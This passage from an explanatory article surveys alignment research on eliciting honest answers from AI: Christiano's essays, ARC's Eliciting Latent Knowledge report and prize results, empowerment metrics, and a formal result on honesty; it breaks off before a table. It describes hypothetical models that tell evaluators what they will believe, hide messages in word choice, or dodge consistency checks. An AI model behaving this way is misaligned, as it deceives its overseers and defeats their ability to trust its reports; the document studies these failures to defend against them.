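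### The company run entirely by A/B tests

In his essay, Christiano agreed that the nearer question removes the need to judge outcomes centuries away. But people still have to judge how well things are going. They need to know which plan would put them in an actually good position next year, and next year's measurements may not be enough to tell.

An A/B test gives two versions of something to two random groups and keeps the version that scores better. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision this way, using only metrics that are easy to check. He expected it to use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, its research would stall, it would be unable to hire, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He worried that facts people can't check will matter just as much to businesses run by superhuman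 systems, and that people who rely on checkable proxies will lose to competitors as quickly as this company would.

Suppose the company runs a month-long test of whether its programmers should stop tidying up old code. They finish each release in 10% less time, so the result favours stopping. But every month of neglect makes later releases take 2% longer. The gain is gone by the sixth month, and after two years a release takes about 45% longer than it did before the change.

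The example also shows a weakness in the analogy. The damage to the code is delayed, but it isn't inaccessible in Christiano's sense, because a two-year test would have found it. Much of the other damage would also show up eventually, as resignations or fines. His argument depends on cases where the damage stays hidden or appears only when it is too late to repair.

Such cases are easiest to find where somebody benefits from hiding the damage. Christiano noted that people can accept hidden harm for a visible gain, for example by leaking critical information or alienating an important ally, and that rivals can tempt them into bad bargains by hiding the harm. The automated manager might reduce next winter's power cuts by sending a foreign supplier detailed plans of the network, so that the supplier's engineers can find faults faster. Next year's figures would look excellent, but they wouldn't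 show what else the supplier had done with the plans.

### What people would prefer on reflection

Wei Dai had raised a similar problem in an earlier discussion. Christiano wanted AI systems to serve what he called a person's short-term preferences-on-reflection. These preferences concern the near future but can be broad, such as wanting to make money and stay in control of it, as opposed to wanting to start a car company. "On reflection" means the system goes by what the person would prefer after thinking it through properly, which may differ from what the person says today. Christiano needed this qualification because users want to be in control of their situation, not just to believe they are, and they may be unable to tell whether they are.

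Dai asked what would happen if the user failed to realize that some resource was valuable. Christiano answered that if the user expected other agents' resources to prove more useful, the AI would serve the user better by doing what those agents were doing. Dai replied with a chess game against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the AI is getting into better positions and still have no remedy except to hand over all the decisions to an AI that aims directly at winning. That option exists in chess because the rules determine who has won, but the minister has no comparable test of success to give her advisory model.

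Preferences-on-reflection were supposed to fill this gap, because someone who had reflected well enough would value every resource correctly. After the essay came out, Dai asked whether the problem was that these preferences might be inaccessible too. Christiano agreed, because what a person would prefer on reflection depends on how good the situation is, and he thought that judgment was inaccessible. He added that he hadn't become more pessimistic about iterated amplification and was only trying to identify its hard cases.

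A shorter horizon helps with facts that merely take time to emerge, since trainers can wait a year for results but not a century. It helps much less with facts that someone is hiding.

### Measuring how many options people have

A commenter on the essay thought part of the problem was fairly easy, because researchers can define resources formally. Money, land and good health are useful for almost any goal, so the commenter proposed measuring a person's position by how well it would serve a wide range of goals, a quantity called average optimal value.

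*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines this quantity for an agent that chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. A reward function R assigns a worth to each state, so it represents a goal. Let V(s, R) be the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s if its goal is R, with later rewards counting for less. The average optimal value of s is then

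A(s) = E[V(s, R)], with R drawn at random from a chosen range of goals.

For instance, suppose an agent chooses one of n outcomes, and the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of the n values averages n/(n + 1), so an agent with one possible outcome scores 0.5 and an agent with three scores 0.75. By this measure, a country that can run its grid by hand, through the manager or from household batteries is better placed than one that can only use the manager, and making this comparison doesn't require knowing what either country's people will eventually want.

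The commenter conceded that average optimal value is itself inaccessible, though less so than a person's true moral values. It can't be measured directly, and it depends on how well someone could achieve goals they will never pursue. Christiano agreed that access to it would be progress, but asked how anyone would get that access. He also thought it left out important things, such as people's safety and the integrity of their deliberation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also notes some problems with it as a measure of power and defines a corrected version.

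Later researchers have turned the idea into objectives for AI systems. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a goal as any set of states that someone might want the world to be in. For each possible goal, the system estimates the chance that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. To measure the person's power, it raises each chance to an exponent greater than 1 (they suggest 2), adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. A person who can attain any of four goals for certain therefore has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of power. The system doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need models of how people with a given goal behave and how the world responds.

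Those models still depend on the inaccessible facts. Suppose that running the grid by hand lets the country attain any of four goals for certain, which is worth 2 bits. Handing the grid to the manager would put eight goals within reach, each with probability p. If p is 0.6, the handover is worth log₂(8 × 0.36), or about 1.5 bits, and the country should refuse it. If p is 0.8, it is worth about 2.4 bits, and the country should accept. The right value of p may depend on whether the operators could take the grid back in a crisis, which the minister can't check.

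Heitzig and Potham take the world model as given and leave empirical tests to a companion paper. Their earlier paper on the same idea, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), cautiously concludes that such an objective might be beneficial, and safer than one based directly on utility.

The experimental support comes from much shorter tasks. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase its user's influence over what happens next. They cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to measure how far each continuation stayed predictable. They trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline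 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. However, a programmer can soon tell whether a suggestion was useful, and Ellis and colleagues note that the underlying measure is hard to compute over long horizons.

People also don't always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that maximizing a person's options may conflict with her goal if pursuing that goal closes off others. A country that signs a binding treaty gives up options on purpose. The paper also raises the question of whose options should count. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the most weight to people with the least power, but a minister could use a similar measure to maximize the freedom of her own government.

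### Judging one day at a time

Christiano and colleagues made a fuller attempt to avoid the long-run question in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. They relied only on narrow elicitation, so a user could ask the model concrete questions but not how good an action's consequences would be.

A narrow answer has to distinguish the ordinary explanation for what people see from other explanations. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. She expects no explanation beyond chance, so a model asked why he said it may answer "chance" even if tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced his choice. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, she assumes that he knows it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that held this knowledge and supplied the word, telling her that he learned it at school would be plainly false.

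The same approach gives some guidance even when people's concepts are wrong. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, while the model bases its predictions on viruses. The model doesn't have to explain viruses to them. If ten people catch the flu at a party, it should answer that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together, but if someone poisoned the guests, it should answer that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the boundaries are fuzzy in this case.

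They thought there was a good chance such modest answers would be enough. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can settle the hard questions later. Ambiguous cases may not matter much, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

To choose actions on this basis, they proposed a chain of delegation:

1. The AI system considers many possible actions and predicts what would follow from each. The predicted worlds contain people, including versions of the user one day later.
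2. The user asks concrete questions about what happens to these people over the next 24 hours. She then picks the person whose decisions she would most trust.
3. The system predicts whom that person would pick, given the chance to ask questions in the same way. It then predicts whom the new delegate would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. The system takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

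The user today, H₀, picks a person, H₁, who would pick H₂, and so on until the last delegate, who judges the far future. The user makes only a local judgment. For example, between a version of herself tomorrow who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, she will probably choose the one who has eaten. She can also choose someone wiser than herself, or even a machine. Since the future is uncertain, a full version of this scheme would have her choose between probability distributions over people.

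Today's minister may have no idea what a grid should be for in 2060, but she can say whether she would rather defer to a version of herself who spends tomorrow questioning independent engineers or one who spends it reading the manager's briefings. Her choice helps determine who makes the next choice. After many such choices, the delegates may understand things about the country's future that she can't.

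Christiano and colleagues hoped it would be enough for a model to work out that future people will be unhappy if they end up powerless; they didn't expect any model to predict in detail what distant delegates would think. The model could then keep people safe, gather flexible influence for them and wait for their instructions. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that an AI system with goals of its own would have a similar problem, because it would be gathering resources for future copies of itself to use. In this scheme the model, rather than the user, judges which resources are valuable, using whatever it has learned about influence.

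The proposal assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while AI systems carry out complex plans on their behalf. It also assumes that people can accept a future in which those systems mostly wait, and that the people in the chain reason sensibly.

Small mistakes could still add up. Thirty years of daily choices make a chain of about 11,000 steps. If each choice had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chain would fail about 10% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would fail about two-thirds of the time. Christiano and colleagues accepted this risk as more or less unavoidable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hope the process ends well.

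People disagree widely about how likely that is. In a discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant thought the risk was easily above 50%, and had in mind failures such as people adopting bad ideas and then asking their AI systems to lock them in. Another guessed 10% for failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% for harder ones. These are only guesses, but even the lower ones are high for a process meant to decide the long-run future.

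### Who evaluates a future

It may be easier for a model to make future people content than to leave them in a good position. Suppose one plan builds up a country's reserves, and in twenty years its people rate their situation 7 out of 10. Another plan squanders the reserves but persuades people to want very little, and they rate their situation 10 out of 10. If the model compares plans using the ratings of the people living under each one, it will choose the second.

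Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted the evaluator of a world to be someone who doesn't live in it. An outside evaluator would ask the model what had happened to the reserves and how the people had come to want so little, and she might give that world 2 out of 10. The system would then gain nothing by manipulating the inhabitants. Ordinary approval ratings lack this protection because they come from the same users the model has been talking to.

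The separation can also lead the evaluator to judge unfairly. Christiano and colleagues noted that her preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is evaluating. If people there have come to want less for good reasons, she may wrongly conclude that they were manipulated.

### Advertisements and unfamiliar air

The separation offers less protection if someone has manipulated the evaluator. For example, if the man who watched the ten-second paperclip advertisement is a delegate, he will approve of a future full of paperclips.

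Christiano and colleagues proposed looking at the other advertisements he might have watched. Beforehand, he would have had no strong preference between them, so he would have been equally willing to delegate to any of the resulting versions of himself. Suppose one of 1,000 such versions gives the paperclip future 100 points and the other 999 give it 1 point each. The average is about 1.1, so the system wouldn't pursue that future. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that it is manipulative.

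This remedy relies on manipulation being rare, which Christiano and colleagues expected because manipulating someone requires selecting actions very carefully. If the grid manager writes the minister's briefings in every world the system considers, the system will only be averaging the judgments of manipulated ministers. To deal with adversaries, the team wanted to include worlds in which the adversaries had acted differently. The model would then have to work out what people would have concluded in those worlds, and the team didn't know whether a model could do that. If the adversary is more sophisticated than the model, the model would also have to reason about the effects of plans it couldn't have devised.

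Averaging can also suppress good ideas. If only one of 1,000 versions of the viewer comes across a sound but unusual argument, the 999 who never heard it will outvote him. Local questions about food and safety can't show whether he found an insight or was misled.

Christiano and colleagues raised a related difficulty with a hypothetical in which people reason well only in the atmosphere they are adapted to. In a slightly different atmosphere, they feel fine at first, but their judgment eventually deteriorates, too slowly for an outside observer to notice. If only 10 of 1,000 possible atmospheres keep people sane, a simple average across all 1,000 gives 99% of the weight to people who have lost their judgment.

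To handle this, they treated the average as a presumption that good arguments could overturn. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions in which humans developed. They didn't favour whatever would happen by default, because that might include manipulation by other people. The model wouldn't have to know why an unfamiliar gas is harmful, but it would have to recognize which changes are risky, or be cautious enough to limit them. For example, it might isolate people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly.

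This works well for air, because people have always breathed roughly the same mixture. The natural conditions for judging an automated power grid are much less clear. People have argued about politics in villages, in newspapers and online, and they would disagree about which of these settings produced the soundest judgment. The model would have to identify which differences matter, and some of its mistakes might not show for decades.

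Christiano and colleagues regarded harmful new environments as a general challenge for humanity rather than a problem with alignment as such. They also wrote that it would take much more work to find out whether their defence against manipulation was viable.

This approach depends on the model answering concrete questions honestly. The user can't visit the worlds she is comparing, so she has to ask the model whether tomorrow's candidates have eaten, whether they are who they appear to be, and whether anyone has hurt or threatened them. If the model gives whatever answers she would find believable, she may choose an impostor on the first day, and the impostor will choose the next delegate.

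## Honest answers and answers that please the evaluator

In his 2020 essay, Christiano explained why the obvious way to get honest answers about things people can't observe might produce a model that tells people whatever they are most likely to believe. The method is to train the model on questions people can check and penalize implausible answers to the rest, in the hope that it learns to report what it has worked out.

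### M, M* and BAD

Christiano compared three models that have the same knowledge of the world but use it differently:

- M reports only accessible facts. It can predict what Alice will say, but it can't say whether she is happy.
- M* has everything M has, plus extra machinery that puts M's internal picture of Alice into words. If the picture implies that she is unhappy, M* says so.
- BAD gives whatever answer will score best. If someone asks whether Alice is happy, it works out which answer that person would find most believable and gives that one.

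Trainers can easily tell M from M*, because M lacks the extra machinery needed to describe Alice's feelings or to invent a convincing story about them. Trainers could require correct answers where they can check and plausible, consistent answers where they can't, and only M* would meet the second requirement.

Unfortunately, BAD would meet it too. Let L(x, y) be the loss, meaning the penalty that trainers give to answer y on question x. Trainers must be able to compute this penalty in order to train with it, so the loss is itself an accessible fact, and a good enough M can predict it. BAD uses M to predict the loss of every possible answer and outputs the answer with the lowest. If those predictions are exactly right, then for every question x

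L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x)),

because M*'s answer is one of those that BAD compares. If the predictions can be wrong by up to δ in either direction, BAD's loss exceeds M*'s by at most 2δ.

A weak model has little information about its trainers, so δ is large and M* may score better. As the model learns more about people and how they grade answers, δ shrinks. Christiano thought M* would have lost its advantage by the time models reached human level. Testing BAD on checkable questions wouldn't expose it, because the true answer scores best on those questions and so BAD outputs the true answer.

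BAD may also be the simpler program. Once M exists, BAD needs only a short instruction to pick the answer with the lowest predicted loss, while M* needs the whole "last mile" of translation, which could be long. Christiano conceded that the argument gets more complicated when there are very many possible answers or when trainers check answers against each other.

### When the labels are wrong

Mistakes by the trainers give BAD an outright advantage. Suppose they label 100,000 answers and are confidently wrong about 20 of them. Training then penalizes an honest model on those 20, but not a model that can predict the mistakes and repeat them. The discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* includes this point and another about wording. Many sentences can express the same correct answer, so a model rewarded for matching a person's exact words has to learn how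 that person thinks, even on questions where honesty would otherwise be enough.

One proposed remedy is to penalize an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. Christiano and colleagues described a simple version in their 2021 report. Trainers generate an alternative to each answer, then give the original a loss of 1 if it is clearly worse and 0 otherwise, so an honest answer is not penalized for unusual wording. They suggested reducing outright mistakes by training another AI to point out ways the evaluator might be wrong, and by rechecking any example that has an unusually large effect on what the model learns. They also noted that a model that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

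Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even training labels with no mistakes would reward a model equally for telling the truth and for saying what the questioner thinks is true. Which of these the model learns then depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

The argument shows that an honest model and a dishonest one can be indistinguishable in training, but it doesn't show which one training will produce. Christiano reports in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that a large fraction of the optimists he has talked to in machine learning expect some strategy to get models to report their beliefs honestly. He adds that many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole project. He wanted to find the simplest case in which honesty is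 hard to get before concluding that the problem is hard.

### A diamond in a vault

The 2021 report describes such a case, in which a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but the devices are too complicated for her to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people and carries them out.

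Some of those actions may protect the diamond. Others may let a robber take it and leave the camera showing a fake, and the owner can't tell from the footage which has happened. To find out, she adds a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" She trains it on cases where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

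Christiano and colleagues simplified the example by assuming that the predictor and the person both represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They described two reporters that training might produce.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and reports which of those descriptions fits.

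The human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them and reports that.

The human simulator differs slightly from BAD, which gets its knowledge of people from M and aims directly at a low loss. The human simulator contains its own description of how a person reasons, so it could arise even if the predictor knew nothing about people. Christiano had BAD in mind in his earlier work, but the 2021 report focuses on the human simulator because it is harder to rule out. A training method might stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, but the reporter could still learn to model people on its own.

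For most purposes the difference doesn't matter. M* and the direct translator are both honest reporters, since they answer with the model's own best estimate of the truth. BAD and the human simulator are both evaluation simulators, since they answer with whatever the evaluator would judge correct. The two kinds would answer as follows when the owner asks whether the diamond is safe:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
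|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Safe | Safe |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| The robber covers the camera with a crooked photograph | An obvious fake | Stolen | Stolen |
| The robber takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake feed | The diamond | Stolen | Safe |

The owner can label the first three cases correctly, and the two reporters agree on all of them. She wanted a reporter for the last case, but she can't label it correctly in the training data because she would call the diamond safe herself.

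Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce the wrong reporter. One coherent situation is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely, because the team wanted a method that would work however capable models become and whatever they learn. A counterexample therefore shows that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work for most real systems.

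### Harder training examples

One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what happened. Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of a few and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong.

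But training could produce a better evaluation simulator, one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would catch every trick the operator could devise, but would miss an attack based on something no person understands. Giving the operator AI assistants raises the limit of what people can understand, but the simulator would still miss attacks beyond that limit.

Entrants in a later prize contest proposed extending this approach by training on the judgments of better and better evaluators, H(1) through H(N), hoping that the model would extrapolate to the truth. The model could instead learn to imitate some evaluator H(K) who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled.

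### Penalties on complexity and time

If the data can't separate the two reporters, trainers can try to favour the honest one by adding a penalty that depends on how the reporter works. The simplest idea is to penalize complexity, because the evaluation simulator has to contain a model of everything the person believes about how the world works, while the honest reporter only has to locate the person's concepts inside the predictor.

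The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose describing how a person reasons takes a million lines of code. The evaluation simulator then needs a million lines however large the predictor is. Translation might take 10,000 lines for a small predictor, but 10 million for one that describes the room in terms of fundamental physical fields, many levels of description below people and diamonds. With that predictor, the penalty favours the evaluation simulator.

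Christiano and colleagues worked through an example with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor simulates individual cells, while the people in this world see only coarse counts and think in terms of moving objects. The honest reporter has to store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, faster than people's knowledge of how objects behave.

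Another idea is to penalize computation. Christiano pointed out in 2020 that BAD uses slightly more computation than just reporting the truth would, because it first works out the truth and then works out what to output. However, he thought a preference for simple models was too useful to replace with a preference for models that use little computation, because the resulting model would be less capable than its rivals.

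In the SmartVault, an evaluation simulator has to work through the person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, whereas an honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking things up may also take a lot of computation, while imitating the person's reasoning on the training examples may take fairly little. Problems that are too hard to compute, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, may give the honest reporter no advantage, because it may be unable to solve them either. Christiano and colleagues found this proposal much more hopeful than the earlier ones, and they couldn't rule out a clever dataset on which answering honestly takes less computation.

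"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for reading the end of the predictor's computation. The evaluation simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor produces last. The honest reporter needs only the information about what happens to the diamond, which the predictor may compute much earlier.

This fails when people's beliefs are settled before the facts are. Suppose a competent robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, the owner will clearly believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet clear whether he will take it. A reporter that saves time by stopping as soon as it can predict her belief will answer "safe".

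A more elaborate proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator, like a dictionary for one language, produces nonsense if the predictor's variables change their meanings. An evaluation simulator reads only the footage and actions, so it works with almost any predictor. But it could avoid the penalty by spot-checking the predictor and outputting nonsense if anything is unfamiliar, so that it works with only one. To do this it has to store a description of that predictor, which can be short even if the predictor is huge. For example, a simulation of a vast number of atoms may apply the same few laws to all of them.

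Christiano had explored a related idea in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He wanted honest answering to offset its own complexity by narrowing down what the model of the person could be. Knowing how the predictor's concepts correspond to a person's also reveals something about how the person thinks, so training could use the same information twice. He combined this with a more complex labelling process to favour the honest model. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up he worked on, identified many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

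### Consistency checks

Trainers can compare answers across many situations instead of judging each answer separately. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, except that the fake footage flickers in one. A reporter that mentions tampering only when the footage flickers is probably reporting what people would notice.

Christiano and colleagues also found a subtler sign. Suppose the vault's software repeatedly accesses a part of its memory, and people consider this harmless. The predictor correctly estimates that this leads to tampering 49% of the time, while people would put the chance at 1%. The predictor and people both give the vault a 1% chance of actually stopping the robber. The predictor therefore assigns about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe, nearly always because of tampering.

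An honest reporter gives those figures and treats the tampering and the vault's success as independent. An evaluation simulator starts from the same predicted footage but explains it as a person would. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely reasons for the diamond to look safe, so the simulator gives each about a 25% chance. It almost never reports both, because either one would explain the footage. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. Trainers could look for this strange pattern and penalize it.

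The counterexample is a reporter that starts with a person's conclusions, looks for suspicious correlations that the check would catch, and adjusts its answers to remove them. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Extracting it from the full predictor could take a lot of computation, but a model only twice as complex as the person's might be accurate enough and need only a tiny fraction of the computation used to run the predictor. Christiano and colleagues said that their argument was far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still make honest reporting require much less computation than cheating.

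In 2020 Christiano had also suggested questioning two models that can't communicate, since the truth might be the easiest story for them to agree on. He doubted that this particular scheme would work. If both models can predict the same evaluator, they can also agree by telling her what she expects to hear.

### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. An entry could win a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples the center had listed. The center still found a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

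Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two robberies produce exactly the same footage but only one succeeds, an honest reporter gives different answers, while an evaluation simulator gives the same answer for both.

But a reporter can vary its answers without making them informative. Suppose the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that determines the result of a simulated random draw, and answer "safe" for 90% of those states and "stolen" for the other 10%, whether or not the diamond is there. Its answers then vary as much as a person's uncertainty allows and depend on the internal state, as the reward requires. The center gave proposals for this kind of reward only honourable mentions, because the random reporter is simple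 and fast whenever the original evaluation simulator is.

Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal activity. Random answers would be hard to use this way. However, the reporter could pass on information through word choice. If it can say either "the diamond is safe" or "the diamond is secure", the choice carries one bit, and ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 messages. Entrants responded by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. A reporter might still encode its message in details the footage leaves open, such as what is happening off camera. The center regarded this as a substantial further assumption and awarded prizes to these entries.

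One entrant proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. A robber might take 1 second to raise a screen showing a fake room, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. The tenth attempt takes about 0.002 seconds, which might fit between two frames of video. An evaluation simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and a safe diamond in the tenth, although the ninth and tenth are almost identical. But a small change inside the predictor doesn't always mean a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, inserting "not" reverses the meaning of one of them, and an honest reporter's answer would have to change abruptly too.

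Another proposal was to make the predictor rely on the reporter. Partway through its work, the predictor would pass its information through the reporter to a second AI that reasons as a person does, and then use the result. Honest translation might improve the predictions, since the second AI would gain nothing from being told what a person would believe anyway. But the reporter could instead describe an imaginary room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The second AI would work out the computer's output in order to understand the room. The predictor would then get the result it needed from a description that had almost nothing to do with the real vault.

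### Using yesterday's model to check today's

Christiano had hoped to exploit the difference between giving an answer because it is the model's best estimate and giving it because it scores well. Weak models might start out honest because they don't know enough about their trainers to do anything else. He thought approaches that rely on this were generally brittle, and worried that people would be optimistic about them before being able to test them. He was a bit more hopeful about a version in which trainers use each model to help check the behaviour of its slightly stronger successor.

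Several prize entries developed a version of this idea. Trainers would build a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize each reporter for how much it differs from the previous one rather than for its total complexity. Answering honestly may be the simplest strategy for the first reporter. After that, updating an honest reporter might require a smaller change than switching to one that simulates the evaluator.

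The counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of making predictions. At first the new method might contribute only 1% to its forecasts, so the predictor changes very little. But an honest reporter needs a whole new translation to interpret the new method. If that translation takes 10 million lines of code and simulating a person takes a million, adding an evaluation simulator for the new part takes less code. The reporter is then honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and tells people what they would believe about the rest. As the predictor relies more on the new method, the dishonest part matters more. The earlier reporter would be little help in detecting this, because it can't interpret the new method either.

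Another option is to keep a model from learning much about its trainers, so that it can't predict which answers will please them. Christiano was sceptical of relying on a smart model's ignorance of its own situation, because the model would probably learn the facts eventually. He preferred to hide random choices from the model or to have a smarter system check it.

Trainers could also look inside the model instead of judging its answers. In an easy case, a single artificial neuron might show whether the diamond is in the room. Even then, they would have to check that the neuron tracks whether the diamond is there rather than whether a person would think it is. In harder cases, the person's concepts correspond to complicated combinations of quantities inside the model, and trainers again need some way to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

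### What the Alignment Research Center concluded

The number and quality of the contest entries surprised the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Several contained ideas or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and none provided a method that worked in every case. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the original work, had described that work's main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems difficult and important.

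Despite these failures, the team still thought the problem might be solvable. They had first thought the hard part was finding any loss that favours an honest reporter over an evaluation simulator. By the time they wrote the 2021 report, several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

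Christiano and colleagues recommended that anyone who had to deal with a powerful system before there was a solution should train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reasoned that a reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't have raised is probably not just repeating what people would think. Some contest entrants proposed keeping the reporters that agree with each other. That could make matters worse, because reporters that simulate the evaluator also agree with each other and may outnumber the honest ones.

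If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being honest, at least one would be honest about 97% of the time. But the chances aren't independent if the predictor is so complex that every penalty favours an evaluation simulator. In that case all ten could report that the diamond is safe.

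## What has been proved about training for honesty

Finding a counterexample to every remedy so far doesn't prove that every remedy must fail. In June 2026, five researchers proved a more general result, which they called an "impossibility", though it is weaker than that word suggests. They showed that a training method can't guarantee an honest model, even if every label is correct, when it judges models only by their behaviour and doesn't favour some models that perform perfectly in training over others.

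### A weather reporter as a diagram

The proof needed exact definitions of belief and honesty. The team based these on causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows, where one of the variables is an agent's decision.

Suppose a village trains a model to report whether it is snowing on a nearby summit. The diagram for this example has chance variables for the summit weather and the satellite data, a decision variable for the model's answer, and a utility variable for the score the answer earns. An arrow runs from the weather to the data because the weather affects the data, and another runs from the data to the answer because the model sees the data before it answers. Each chance variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it.

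A policy is a rule for answering, such as "say snow whenever the satellite shows thick cloud". A snowier winter or a less reliable satellite would change the tables, and researchers call such a change a distribution shift. An agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy earns the highest possible expected score under each of them.

A latent variable is one that the developers can't observe. The villagers can observe the valley weather and the model's answers, but the summit weather is latent for them. They have to calculate the score from what they can observe, so the score can't depend directly on the summit weather.

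Let Y be the summit weather and o be everything the model observes. An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where Pr_A gives the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess, and it may be wrong.

The team illustrated the difference with two football referees who rely on their linesmen to call offside. The first referee's linesmen are right 99% of the time, and he repeats their calls, including the wrong ones. The second referee's linesmen are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest, though they sometimes say something false.

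### When honest answers are also true

Better judgment can correct an agent's reasoning errors, but it can't correct faulty information. When neither problem is present, honesty and truthfulness provably coincide. In suitable environments, if the agent's observations are enough to determine the value of a variable Y, its best guess about Y is always correct above some level of capability.

The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which showed that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data, however it was trained. If the agent's expected score is never more than δ below the best possible under any distribution shift, the probabilities in its model differ from the real ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. If the observations determine Y, the real probability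 of the correct value is 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, the agent therefore considers the correct value the most probable. If C were 10, for example, this would hold for any δ below 0.05.

Rewarding true answers wherever trainers can check them seems like a simple way to train for honesty. Such rewards can encourage honesty even in an agent that makes mistakes. If a referee earns a bonus for each correct call, and an infallible video review checks every call after the match, he maximizes his bonus by reporting his best guess.

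Forecasters use a similar idea. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability r that it will snow and receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if it does and r² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². This is lowest when r = p, so she does best by announcing the probability she believes.

But these schemes work because somebody learns the outcome and bases the reward on it. An auctioneer can also get bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them by selling it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, but this method takes the bidders' goals as given. Trainers who want to elicit a model's knowledge need it to stay honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers. They therefore have to shape the model's goal, and they can't tell from a good score which goal it has acquired.

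### Two goals with the same score

Suppose a ranger labels the model's answers by looking at a webcam on the summit. When ice covers the lens, the picture turns white and she records snow, even if the sky is clear. The model can use the satellite data to work out both the weather and whether ice covers the lens. An honest reporter gives its best guess about the weather, while an evaluation simulator predicts what the ranger will record.

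As an illustration, here is how often each would match the ranger's labels over 100 training days:

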